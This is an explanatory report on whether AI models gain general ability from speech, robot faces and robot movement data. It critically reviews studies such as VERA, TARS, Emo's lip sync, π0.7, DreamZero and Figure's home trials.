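One reason is that speech takes many more units than text to represent the same words. Ramapuram and colleagues estimate that a second of conversation contains about three words, or four text tokens, while their own system represents it with 80 slices of sound. Cuervo and Marxer's models could take in only about a dozen sentences at once, too few to follow the plot of an audiobook. They therefore used a speech synthesiser to turn very short synthetic stories, written for language models, into 72,000 hours of audio. Training on this audio improved the story scores at every model size, which made it one of the more effective ways to teach an audio-only model.

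In April 2026, Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple tried a different kind of model, continuous diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until speech remains. They chose it because sorting sounds into a fixed set throws information away. In the main experiments, the model was given ten seconds of a recording and generated the next 30. To measure how language-like the result was, the team compared how often short runs of speech sounds occurred in generated and real speech.

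Both the error and the language measure improved predictably with compute, as in the older kind of model, and the team concluded that diffusion does not fundamentally change the outlook. At higher compute, however, a wide range of model sizes worked almost equally well, which could make the finished models cheaper to run. The team trained no text models for comparison, so it has no new estimate to set against the factor of 1,400.

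Most measures of sound quality came close to those of real recordings with little compute, long before the quality of the language did. A robot's natural voice is poor evidence that what it says makes sense.

The team then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It produced emotional speech in several voices and languages but couldn't stay coherent for long. Even this model had some indirect help from text, because it used the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on recordings with transcripts. With that encoder, its error fell below the minimum the team had estimated for the smaller design, which suggests that better ways of representing sound could still lower the minimum. But the team considers further scaling impractical with present data and compute unless someone finds a better representation or method, or brings text back in.

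In October 2026 the payments company Block announced Dessa, a conversational model trained only on recorded human speech. It listens while it talks, laughs mid-sentence and runs on a high-end laptop. The Tribune's *Jack Dorseys Block launches Dessa* quotes Block's claim that Dessa learned language from "hundreds of times fewer words" than a large language model. That would be impressive only if Dessa knew as much, and Block itself jokes that language models also have to learn programming. The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey’s Block unveils new voice AI model* (2026) notes that Block has published no evaluation.

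The demonstrations show that a model can learn to chat from audio alone, but they also contain odd mistakes. NDTV Profit's *Jack Dorsey's Block Unveils Dessa AI Model That Laughs* (2026) describes the model mistaking its partner for someone called Ronaldo and drifting from Christopher Nolan's films to another director's Superman films. How such a model acquires facts matters most for general ability, and Block lists this as a question for research.

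### Harder questions, spoken aloud

Most voice systems start from a text model, so they don't have to learn to reason from sound. But they can still lose some of their reasoning ability when a question is spoken. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this modality gap in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* with VERA, a set of 2,931 spoken questions adapted from five written benchmarks. They dropped questions that needed a diagram or required remembering too much, rewrote the rest to be read aloud, and gave them to 12 voice systems.

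The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of those systems and two text models:

| System | Competition maths | Web research | Graduate science | Long documents | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 27.4 | 11.3 |
| LiveAnswer, a chain using GPT-5 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.5 | 16.5 |
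| GPT-5 at low effort, text | 74.8 | 12.3 | 42.2 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that GPT-realtime scores almost 69 points lower than GPT-5 in mathematics. They suspect that live speech is the cause. A text model can draft an answer and revise it, but a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said.

Some obvious remedies didn't help much. When Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, used a mode that gives it time to think, its delay rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and its average score fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Clearer speech didn't seem to help either, since systems with few errors in their spoken output also reasoned poorly.

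LiveAnswer, the team's own system, was the most successful attempt. GPT-5 did the reasoning, and a faster model turned it into spoken explanations. The system recovered most of the mathematics score but failed on long documents, where the questions require exact wording that the faster model didn't preserve. Some of its losses therefore came from the narration, even when GPT-5 had reasoned well.

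I doubt that live speech explains most of the gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5. GPT-4o, an older text model, answered in writing and still averaged only 16.5 per cent, about five points above GPT-realtime. Much of the gap may exist because GPT-5 is a far stronger model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of speech across commercial systems with different designs and training. Giving each voice model the same questions in writing would have isolated it better, but they decided against this because those models are built for speed even when given text.

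Cui and colleagues made a tighter comparison by testing each speech model against the text model it was built from or a close relative. They also built a system, TextPro-SLM, to shrink the gap. Its encoder, a modified Whisper, produces a transcript and a list of numbers describing how the person spoke. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, receives the transcript as ordinary text, preceded by a single summary of the voice. They then trained the language model on about 1,000 hours of speech, partly by having it imitate the original Qwen's answers to the same transcripts.

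On six general tests, the average gap was 0.7 points, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni, a leading speech model of the same size. Mathematics was harder:

| Model | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written questions | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| TextPro-SLM, spoken | 81.4 | 77.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken | 74.3 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| Kimi-Audio, spoken | 66.1 | 59.7 | 30.4 |

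TextPro-SLM nearly closes the gap on elementary mathematics but leaves one of almost 11 points at college level. It narrows the gap by giving the language model input that is very close to text. That's a sensible way to build a voice assistant, but the mathematical ability still comes from the written material that Qwen learned from.

### Voice models in late 2026

Some of VERA's conclusions no longer hold for the newest voice models. Artificial Analysis made Big Bench Audio, described in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), by converting written reasoning questions into speech. In late November 2026, its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Ming-3.0-audio-flash first on this test, with 99.8 per cent. Phonic 1.1 scored 99.5 per cent and began to speak after 0.8 seconds, so a quick reply no longer rules out good reasoning. Thinking time now helps too,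 as OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8 per cent at its minimal setting and 96.6 per cent at its high one.

These scores don't show that voice has caught up with text on difficult problems. GPT-realtime averaged 11.3 on VERA. Lin and colleagues probably tested the August 2025 version, which scores 83.3 per cent on Big Bench Audio. Big Bench Audio is evidently much easier, and the best models score close to its maximum.

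Natural conversation is still difficult for voice models. Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* uses 452 conversations recorded by people, with hesitations, interruptions and background noise. The test is hard by design, because the contributors kept each conversation going until a model failed. To pass, a model's last reply has to meet every requirement. GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.5 per cent at its highest setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. Google reports 36.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which also scores 96.6 on Big Bench Audio.

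Some failures begin with mishearing. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked users why they had rejected one of two spoken replies. Early in a conversation, the most common reason was that the model had misheard them. After about ten turns, users complained more about the content of the answer.

The leaderboard also tests how well models complete tasks for a simulated caller. GPT-Live-1, listed with GPT-6 Astra in its version name, scored 74.5 per cent, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 45.7. GPT-Live-1 was instructed to pass reasoning and tool use to its backend model. Its simulated caller was also slightly different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the result is what we would expect if the voice model gained from a stronger general model behind it.

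### A study in which written answers improved

The best evidence that speech might improve a general model comes from *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues set out to improve spoken answers with a method called TARS, and written answers improved as well. Average accuracy on two sets of written multiple-choice questions rose from 76.17 to 78.56 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 78.39 to 83.82 per cent in a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They suggest that knowledge learned from speech can strengthen reasoning about text.

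The training used 9,953 questions, each available as text and as synthetic speech. It worked by reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempted each question eight times, four times from the recording and four times from the text.
2. Every attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for the right format.
3. Attempts from the recording could earn two more rewards. One was for internal states similar to those behind a correct written attempt, and the other was for an answer with a similar meaning.
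4. Training made the better attempts more likely. It compared spoken attempts only with other spoken ones, because otherwise the easier written attempts would usually have won.

So the model practised reasoning questions in writing as well as in speech, and that practice alone could have raised the written scores. Wang and colleagues checked this in Phi-4 by training another copy on the written questions only. This table uses a slightly different scoring program, so the figures differ a little from those above:

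| Phi-4 version | Written questions | Spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.10 | 63.16 |
| Before training, told to reason step by step | 78.50 | 70.06 |
| Trained on written questions only | 83.76 | 76.86 |
| Trained with TARS on both | 83.56 | 79.57 |

By this report's measure, transfer from speech to written questions is 83.56 − 83.76, or −0.20 points, too small to count as help or harm. The gain in Phi-4 came from the extra training rather than from speech. Wang and colleagues use the comparison to show that speech training doesn't damage written reasoning, and it supports that conclusion well. They didn't run it on Qwen2.5-Omni, so speech could in principle have contributed to that model's smaller gain.

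A more generous reading is that spoken practice is a fair substitute for written practice. This holds if the text-only copy spent all its attempts on written questions, because TARS then got the same result with half as many attempts at written questions. But the recordings were synthetic readings of written questions, so they contained no knowledge that the text lacked.

Transfer from writing to speech was large. Training on written questions alone raised spoken accuracy by 13.7 points, more than four fifths of the gain TARS achieved. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to reason step by step, since simply instructing the model to do so added almost seven points. A builder who wants a talking robot to reason better could get most of the improvement without recording any speech.

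### What a transcript leaves out

Real speech contains information that text lacks. Tone can show whether words are sincere or sarcastic, a pause can mean doubt, and a voice gives clues to the speaker's emotion, age and accent. Models can learn to pick up some of this. TextPro-SLM correctly identified emotion in 60.5 per cent of cases and age group in 64.9 per cent, but accent, with four options to choose from, in only 45.1 per cent.

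Siegel, in *Real Speech Breaks AI (And What We're Doing to Fix It)*, reports that in conversation, models were considerably worse at remembering something audible only in the recording than something a person had said. Reasoning in words may even make models worse at using what they hear. When Wang and colleagues told Phi-4 to think step by step on a test of fine details such as intonation, its score fell from 56.7 to 51.5 per cent.

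These tests all measure how well a model understands speakers. None of the studies here measured whether learning to hear tone or emotion makes a model better at skills such as mathematics or programming. Cui and colleagues came closest when they trained a version of TextPro-SLM only to recognise and describe voices, without having it imitate the original Qwen's answers. It averaged 69.9 per cent on the six general tests, while the original Qwen, reading transcripts from the same encoder, averaged 79.7. Learning about voices therefore reduced the model's general ability, much as learning movements does in many robot models. Imitating Qwen's answers prevented the loss and brought the full system to 82.5.

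The case for learning from speech is stronger for unwritten languages. Software can transcribe a recorded lecture or interview in English, and a text model can learn the contents. This doesn't work for a language without a writing system, and its speakers may know things that nobody has written down in any language. Cuervo and Marxer suggest that audio-only models could be attractive for languages with little text, provided that a text model's knowledge doesn't carry over to speech in another language. They trained only on English, so their results don't test the idea. If it worked, a model could gain knowledge that no text contains, though the recordings could be collected with a microphone and wouldn't require a robot with a face.

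## What robot faces learn, and where else it can be used

Learning to control a face requires a physical robot, because engineers can't calculate exactly how a set of motors will stretch a silicone skin. Emo, a robotic head built at Columbia University, learned to control its face by moving at random and recording what happened. Robot arms and walking robots have learned to control their bodies in much the same way, so the method is widely useful. What Emo learned is much less widely useful, because it describes one particular face.

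### How Emo learned to smile

According to *Eye, Robot* (2026), engineers tuned the expressions of early robot faces by hand, and such expressions look mechanical. Emo learns its expressions instead. It has 26 motors under a soft blue skin and a camera in each pupil. *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (Evarts, 2024) describes how Emo made random movements in front of a camera for a few hours. The team stored each set of motor commands with a picture of the resulting face, and nobody had to label the pictures. A neural network then learned which commands produce a given expression. The team calls this a self-model, a learned model of the robot's own body.

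Another network learned from nearly 800 videos of people to predict a person's coming facial expression from small early movements. Its input is nine consecutive video frames, each reduced to the positions of 113 points on the face, according to *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (2024). The self-model then converts the prediction into motor commands.

The 2024 paper *Human-robot facial coexpression* reports that Emo could predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before it appeared. This lets the robot smile at the same time as the person instead of copying the smile late, which looks insincere. In thousands of tests on new videos, Emo produced the right expression in sync with the person more than 70 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile — and smile back*.

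The 2024 paper also says that smiling in time with someone requires correctly inferring their emotional state. I think this overstates what Emo does. Its network receives only the positions of points on a face, and it could time a smile well without information about why the person is smiling.

### How Emo learned to move its lips

Emo had no voice in 2024. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, gave it a mouth that can move in ten independent ways. Its motors can push the lips as well as pull them, which the cables in many older faces can't do. The training went like this:

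1. The robot moved its mouth at random while a camera filmed it. This gave 20,000 pictures, each with its motor commands.
2. A network learned to compress each picture into 16 numbers from which it could rebuild the picture.
3. A speech synthesis program read sentences aloud. Wav2Lip, an existing program that makes faces in videos appear to speak, then generated an artificial video of Emo's face saying them.
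4. For each artificial frame, the software found the real picture with the closest 16 numbers and took its motor commands as an approximation. The team added random variation and repeated the process four times to get closer to the movements of speech.
5. A further network learned to turn the 16-number descriptions into smooth movement, taking the robot's last two commands into account.

The last network's training included a special penalty for lips that fail to close, because people notice at once when a mouth stays open on a "b", "p" or "m":

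*training error = average motor error + λ × closure error*

λ sets how heavily the closure error counts.

In the paper on Columbia Engineering's robot Emo, the knowledge of which lip shapes go with which sounds comes from Wav2Lip, which other researchers had developed for video. Emo's own training taught it to reproduce Wav2Lip's pictures on its silicone face. Columbia's press release, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), however, says the robot learned to imitate human lips by watching hours of YouTube videos. The networks that move the face also don't include a language model, although the press release calls the approach a "vision-to-action" language model, or VLA.

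Hu and colleagues compared Emo's lips with the artificial video for three sentences. The error is the average squared difference between the two sets of 16 numbers, so lower is better:

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained networks | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| Timing shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| Timing shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
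| Picking the stored picture with the most similar facial landmarks | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random commands from the recordings | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Opening the jaw further for louder sound | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

Many talking robots use the loudness method, which did worse than random commands. But the test compared the robot's face with Wav2Lip's video rather than a person, so a robot that copied Wav2Lip's mistakes would still score well.

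The team also asked 1,300 people to watch one clip each and choose which of three robot videos best matched an artificial reference video. The trained networks won 62.5 per cent of the votes, the loudness method 23.2 and the landmark method 14.4. People preferred the loudness method to the landmark method even though the loudness method's error was roughly twice as large on two of the three sentences, so the error score is evidently an unreliable guide to what looks right. Hu and colleagues say they need a better measure of what matters to people. They say the survey was meant to show an improvement over simpler methods, not that the lips look human.

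Emo's errors in ten other languages were within the range for English, although the team tested only one sentence in each. This is not very surprising, because Wav2Lip handles the sounds, many mouth shapes recur across languages, and the robot doesn't need to know what the words mean.

Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, told Columbia Engineering that the robot had particular difficulty with hard sounds such as "B" and sounds that pucker the lips, such as "W". The robot's timing could also improve, since people usually start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound. Hu and colleagues think training on matched recordings of sound, video and motor commands would help.

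### A face that also listens

A robot in conversation spends much of its time listening, which Emo's lip training doesn't cover. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, describes a face that moves when it talks and also reacts to the other speaker.

The system receives audio from both speakers. A gate detects whose turn it is and passes on that person's audio. A network then produces 55 numbers for each moment, of which 52 describe the expression, such as how far each brow is raised, and three describe the angle of the head. Separate small networks for the eyebrows, eyes, mouth and jaw turn the expression into commands for 21 facial motors, while three more motors move the neck.

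The team compared the network's output with recordings of real conversations. When speaking, its overall expression error was 0.38, compared with 0.57 for DualTalk, the only rival that also listens. Its lip error was 3.04, slightly higher than the 2.98 of EmoTalk, which only speaks. When listening, its upper-face movement error was 21.12, compared with 29.77 for DualTalk. DualTalk needs the other person's future movements as input, so it can't run live.

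The team then asked 100 people to give robot performances of four dialogues a score out of ten. The full system scored higher than versions that didn't react while listening, kept the neck still, moved it at random or moved only the mouth. Accurate lip movements alone are therefore not enough to make a conversation look natural, though the ratings don't measure whether the robot understands what is said.

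### What other machines can reuse

The network that turns sound into expressions can work with many faces, but each new head needs its own map from expressions to motors. To train this map, the animatronics team takes 3,000 pictures of the face at different motor settings. Collecting them takes about 15 minutes, and training takes about eight more.

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, applied Columbia's method to their own robot head, which has 34 motors. Emo's trained map did not carry over to the new face, so they had to retrain the method on 129,431 pairs of pictures and motor positions. It then worked far better than the simple methods, as it had on Emo, with a lip error of 0.0202 on one sentence, compared with 0.4520 for landmark matching.

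Their own system went a little further by learning one numerical description of facial movement from videos of people, digital characters and their robot. Its error on the same sentence was 0.0158. But the last step, turning that description into motor movements, still needed recordings of that particular robot.

| Part of the system | Where else it could work |
|---|---|
| Moving at random and learning from the results | Other faces, arms and legged robots, with new recordings |
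| Turning sound into expressions | Other robot heads and on-screen characters |
| Predicting a smile | Any device with a camera pointed at someone's face |
| Turning expressions into Emo's motor commands | Emo only |

Random movement is the method with the widest use. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), a robot arm moved freely for about three hours inside a ring of five cameras. A network learned what space the arm would fill for any position of its joints, to within about one per cent of the arm's workspace. The arm then used this self-model to reach targets and avoid obstacles, which it had not been trained to do. According to *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), the arm could also detect a broken motor and adjust.

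Other robots have done similar things. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only brief video of a robot moving. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that can pick itself out among several bodies in view, because its own body is the one that moves when it sends a command. But the method needs a lot of data (*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, 2026), and Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blurred pictures and cluttered backgrounds make existing versions much less accurate.

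Engineers can apply self-modelling to almost any robot, but each self-model describes only one body, so a general method of learning is not the same as general-purpose capability. Lipson calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but admits that the arm's version is trivial compared with a person's. The arm can predict where its elbow will be, which is useful for planning a movement but doesn't give it goals or information about anything beyond its own shape.

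### No test on unrelated tasks

None of these face studies reports that face training improved a model on an unrelated task. They measured lips, expressions, head movement and people's opinions. Most of their networks output only facial movements or motor commands, so they can't answer the questions in a general test. The language models that supply the conversation can, but the face training doesn't change their weights.

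A proper test of whether videos of faces help a general model would compare a model trained on them with a matched model trained on other video. The most likely benefit is probably in understanding people, because an expression often shows whether someone is joking or confused. But a model could learn that from ordinary videos of conversations, without a robot.

### Lipson's "missing link"

Lipson and Hu believe facial expression is the "missing link" of robotics. Lipson argues that humanoid research concentrates on legs and hands, although the face matters just as much wherever robots deal with people. "There is no future where all these humanoid robots don't have a face," he said. People forgive a robot for walking oddly, but they don't forgive an odd face, and a robot whose eyes and lips move wrongly will always seem uncanny.

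This is a claim about what people will accept. It could be true of a robot whose conversation comes entirely from ChatGPT, and Hu describes combining the robot with ChatGPT as adding depth to the connection a person feels. The claim may be too strong, since a warehouse robot has little need for facial expressions. It is more plausible for home help or elderly care, though the lip study measured how well the lips matched a video and didn't test whether people would want the robot around.

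A claim about intelligence would need a further step, such as people talking more to a robot they like and the robot learning from those conversations. Breazeal hoped this would happen with Kismet. Lipson promises that Emo will improve the more it interacts with people, but the improvements he and Hu describe are in facial gestures, and in the published experiments the robot learned from recordings, not conversations.

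### Why a convincing face makes a robot seem cleverer

A person who smiles at the right point in a story has usually followed it. But a robot's well-timed smile is no evidence of good reasoning, because one program may time the smile while another produces the words. People still react to the robot as they would to a person. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* describes experiments in which people's faces responded spontaneously to an android's expressions. Even Lipson, who calls himself a "jaded roboticist", reports smiling back.

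Researchers working on robot expressions have mostly tried to make robots look as if they feel emotions, according to *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Engadget's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* describes a robot that sheds a tear when a demonstrator asks it to. A pump-like system releases the liquid after software classifies the conversation as sad.

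In a controlled experiment, Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2018, *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*) had people play a strategic game with or against an android. The players responded to what its expressions meant for the game rather than simply mirroring them. When the android was an opponent, for example, its smile was a bad sign for the player. People evidently read a robot's face for information about the situation, much as they would a person's.

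Engadget also reports a 2023 study in which people rated robots whose expressions matched the tone of a conversation as more likable, trustworthy and human-like than robots that showed no expression or the wrong one. But people can like and trust a robot without thinking it intelligent, and Hofree and colleagues didn't measure perceived intelligence. The experiments therefore support the explanation but don't prove that a better face makes people think a robot is more intelligent. The more direct evidence is informal, such as audiences' belief that Sophia was more aware than it was.

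Publicity can encourage the same mistake. Creative Machines Lab's *hello world_* presents an album by Emo, "who sings about its experiences as a new robot". Hu and colleagues' paper says the song in their demonstration came from Suno, a music-generating service. The paper is more cautious, and warns that robots with convincing faces could win unearned trust, especially from children, older adults and people with cognitive decline.

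## How far robot skills carry over to new tasks, places and bodies

Emo's knowledge of its own motors works on only one face, but skills for handling objects carry over further. In 2026, robots did chores in homes they had never entered, and a pair of industrial arms folded shirts although nobody had trained those arms to fold anything. Robot learning is becoming more general within the physical world. But most of the new tasks closely resembled old ones, and robots usually succeeded less often when the task or the body was new.

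Working in a new place is different from doing a new task. A robot that can make the bed in any house may still be unable to fry an egg. Videos of robots rarely make the difference clear, so it matters which abilities the researchers scored and which they only filmed.

### Learning from video of people

Filming people at their chores costs much less than steering robots through the same chores by remote control. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested when such video helps a robot. They started from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, and proceeded as follows:

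1. People wore a camera on the head, and in most cases small ones on the wrists, while they repeated four chores. This produced 14 hours of video.
2. Software worked out how the head and 17 points on each hand had moved. The team treated part of the hand as if it were a robot's gripper, so that human and robot movements had the same form.
3. The team labelled each short action in words.
4. It then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human video and recordings of a robot doing the most similar chore.

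Each test included something that appeared only in the human video. The scores are percentages:

| Chore | What only the human video contained | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57 | 78 |

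The human video helped only models that had already trained on varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of pretraining, the broad training that comes before fine-tuning. Some models had no robot pretraining, and others were pretrained on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the scene and task combinations in the company's data for the target robots. Human video didn't help the models with none or a quarter. With half, it still didn't help on the dresser and may have done harm. The gains were clear with three quarters or more, and grew further when the team added data from other kinds of robot.

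No robot in the training data had ever sorted eggs. More varied pretraining made the model much better at learning the sorting rule from the human video, but didn't teach the robot to sort eggs without that video.

Kareer and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for human and robot recordings. Without robot pretraining, the two formed separate clusters, but they overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. The model may have learned to represent a hand and a gripper similarly when they do the same thing. However, better pretraining could have produced both the overlap and the scores without one causing the other.

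The study shows less about new places than the table might suggest, because for the spice rack task the team filmed people in the same kitchen where it later tested the robot. The robot had never worked there, but its training data included video of the room. Each new chore was also a close variant of something the robot could already do.

Human video didn't always replace data from the target robot. It worked about as well on the dresser and egg tasks, but on the table task human video alone scored 25 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for data from the target robot. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped with the table task, but again less than data from the target robot. A model with enough varied pretraining seems to learn from human video roughly as it would from data recorded on another kind of robot.

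### DreamZero

A VLA learns which movement suits an image and an instruction. DreamZero, a system from NVIDIA, also predicts what the camera will see next. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They trained it to produce the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the movements that would make that video come true. This amounts to splitting the problem into two parts:

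*P(video and movements) = P(video, given what the robot has seen and the instruction) × P(movements, given the video)*

P stands for probability. The generator had already learned much of the first part from web video, so it needed the robot data mainly to learn the second. After each burst of movement, the system replaces its predicted frames with real camera frames, which stops errors in the video from building up.

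The team trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of remote-controlled work by one type of two-armed robot, then tested it in new places with new objects. On ten tasks that were not in the robot data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5 per cent "task progress", which gives credit for finishing part of a task. The best VLA in the comparison averaged 16.3 per cent.

Progress scores are more generous than completion rates. In a separate test with a single arm, DreamZero made 49 per cent progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5 per cent of its attempts. The two VLAs completed fewer, at 12.5 and 7.5 per cent.

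Ye and colleagues then filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the ten unfamiliar tasks. They recorded no hand positions, so DreamZero could learn only from the pictures. After further training on this video mixed with the original robot data, DreamZero's average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent.

The gain is promising but uncertain. The two averages have standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points, so if the measurements are independent, the 16-point gain has a standard error of about 13 and could be due to chance. A second trial makes chance less likely: 20 minutes of video from another robot raised progress to 55.4 per cent. But the comparison was with DreamZero before the extra training, so some of the improvement could have come from training for longer. Training a matched model for the same extra time on the original data alone would show whether it did.

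Some of DreamZero's most striking results have no scores, so they show what the model can sometimes do but not how often it succeeds. The team gave it more than 100 other tasks, such as popping a balloon, and published videos of the attempts. The team also adapted the model to a different robot with 30 minutes of data, and reports that the robot could then handle objects it hadn't trained on, including pumpkins and teddy bears.

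### One policy for several bodies

Robots have different numbers and kinds of joints, which makes it awkward to train one policy on all of them. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, addresses this with a policy that can output 81 numbers, with fixed places for arms, grippers, fingered hands, torso and head. Each robot uses the places that match its body, and training ignores the rest. Recordings from any robot with arms can therefore improve the arm movements of all the others.

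Li and colleagues compared separate policies for three tasks with one policy trained jointly on several tasks and robots. Average success was 86.67 per cent with the separate policies and 91.67 per cent with the joint one. They suggest that what a policy learns from one robot body about interacting with the world can help it control another.

The evidence for this is weak. The whole improvement came from pouring wine, where successes rose from 16 to 19 out of 20, and three extra successes could easily be luck. Sprinkling petals, on the same robot, stayed at 17 out of 20, and picking up spatulas, on a different robot with fingered hands, stayed at 19. The wine policy may therefore have benefited from a second task rather than a second body. To isolate the effect of the body, the team would need to compare training on several tasks with one robot to training on the same tasks spread over several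 robots.

The effect was larger in another comparison in the report. With the same robot data and training method, a policy built on RynnBrain succeeded in 86.67 per cent of trials, while one built on the general model Qwen succeeded in 60 per cent. RynnBrain is a version of Qwen trained further on material about physical scenes, such as where to hold a mug. That further training seems to have helped on all three tasks.

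*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a skill can move to a new body. Physical Intelligence had recorded small, light robots folding laundry. It then tested its new model, π0.7, on folding T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included these arms doing other tasks, but not laundry. The robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

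For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same job by remote control. They had used the small robots extensively but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms, and they got no practice. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. People would presumably improve after a few attempts, so the result doesn't show that π0.7 can match an expert on a familiar machine. But π0.7 did adapt the skill to the bigger arms. On the small robots, operators often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 made the UR5e arms grasp it from straight above, which suited them better.

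### The air fryer

π0.7 can learn from flawed recordings because the team labels them. Each recording may carry a description of the current step, a quality score from one to five, its length and a note of any mistakes. When the robot works, the team asks for top quality and no mistakes. The system can also use an image generator to picture how the scene should look a few seconds later, and pass that picture to the robot as a goal.

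Physical Intelligence tested its model on kitchen appliances for which the company had deliberately collected no demonstrations. In the best-known test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. A video in the company's own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), shows that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when it received just that instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with commands such as "open the air fryer".

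The company then used the coaching sessions to train another model to give the commands. With this model, the robot could do the job without a person about as well as it had with one. Ai and colleagues scored both versions over repeated trials rather than relying only on a video. But the second model learned its plan from the person, so the ability that carried over to the new appliance was following each command.

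Even the air fryer wasn't completely new to the model. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with related material from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much data, they can't be sure which tasks are really unseen. They argue that this matters little in practice, because a robot that can recombine old skills saves its owner from collecting new data. That's a fair point about usefulness, but it gives less reason to expect success at a task that doesn't closely resemble any in the data.

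Across the experiments, π0.7 often succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks, and in 60 to 80 per cent at unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Physical Intelligence began offering its newer models to developers in October 2026, so outsiders can now try their own tasks on them.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, has run a larger test in new places. On 17 September 2026 it announced a system called Helix 2.5. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set the robot to work there with no new training. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists the chores as tidying a living room, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed.

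The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. The scoring was strict. In the living room, for instance, an attempt counted as a failure unless the robot put every toy, usually about 15, in the basket.

Figure had pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. A version without that pretraining completed only 8.3 per cent of its attempts. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* says Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same. The pretrained version had more training overall, but the difference in completion rates is so large that the videos probably account for most of it.

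The experiment is good evidence of transfer to new homes and objects, but it didn't test new tasks. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other buildings, and it used a fixed version of the system for each chore. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, so viewers can see how the robot works, but the success rate is Figure's own count. The company cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics.

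### The 100,000-year data gap

All these robots learned from far less physical data than language models get from text. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the difference a "100,000-year data gap" in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2025. The figure is roughly how long a person would take to read the text used to train a large language model. For example, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has processed about 11 trillion words. At 230 words a minute, with no breaks for sleep, reading them would take:

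*11 trillion words ÷ 230 words a minute ÷ 525,600 minutes a year ≈ 91,000 years*

A thousand robots working day and night would need a century to record 100,000 years of experience. DreamZero's main robot dataset, by comparison, contains about three weeks of recordings.

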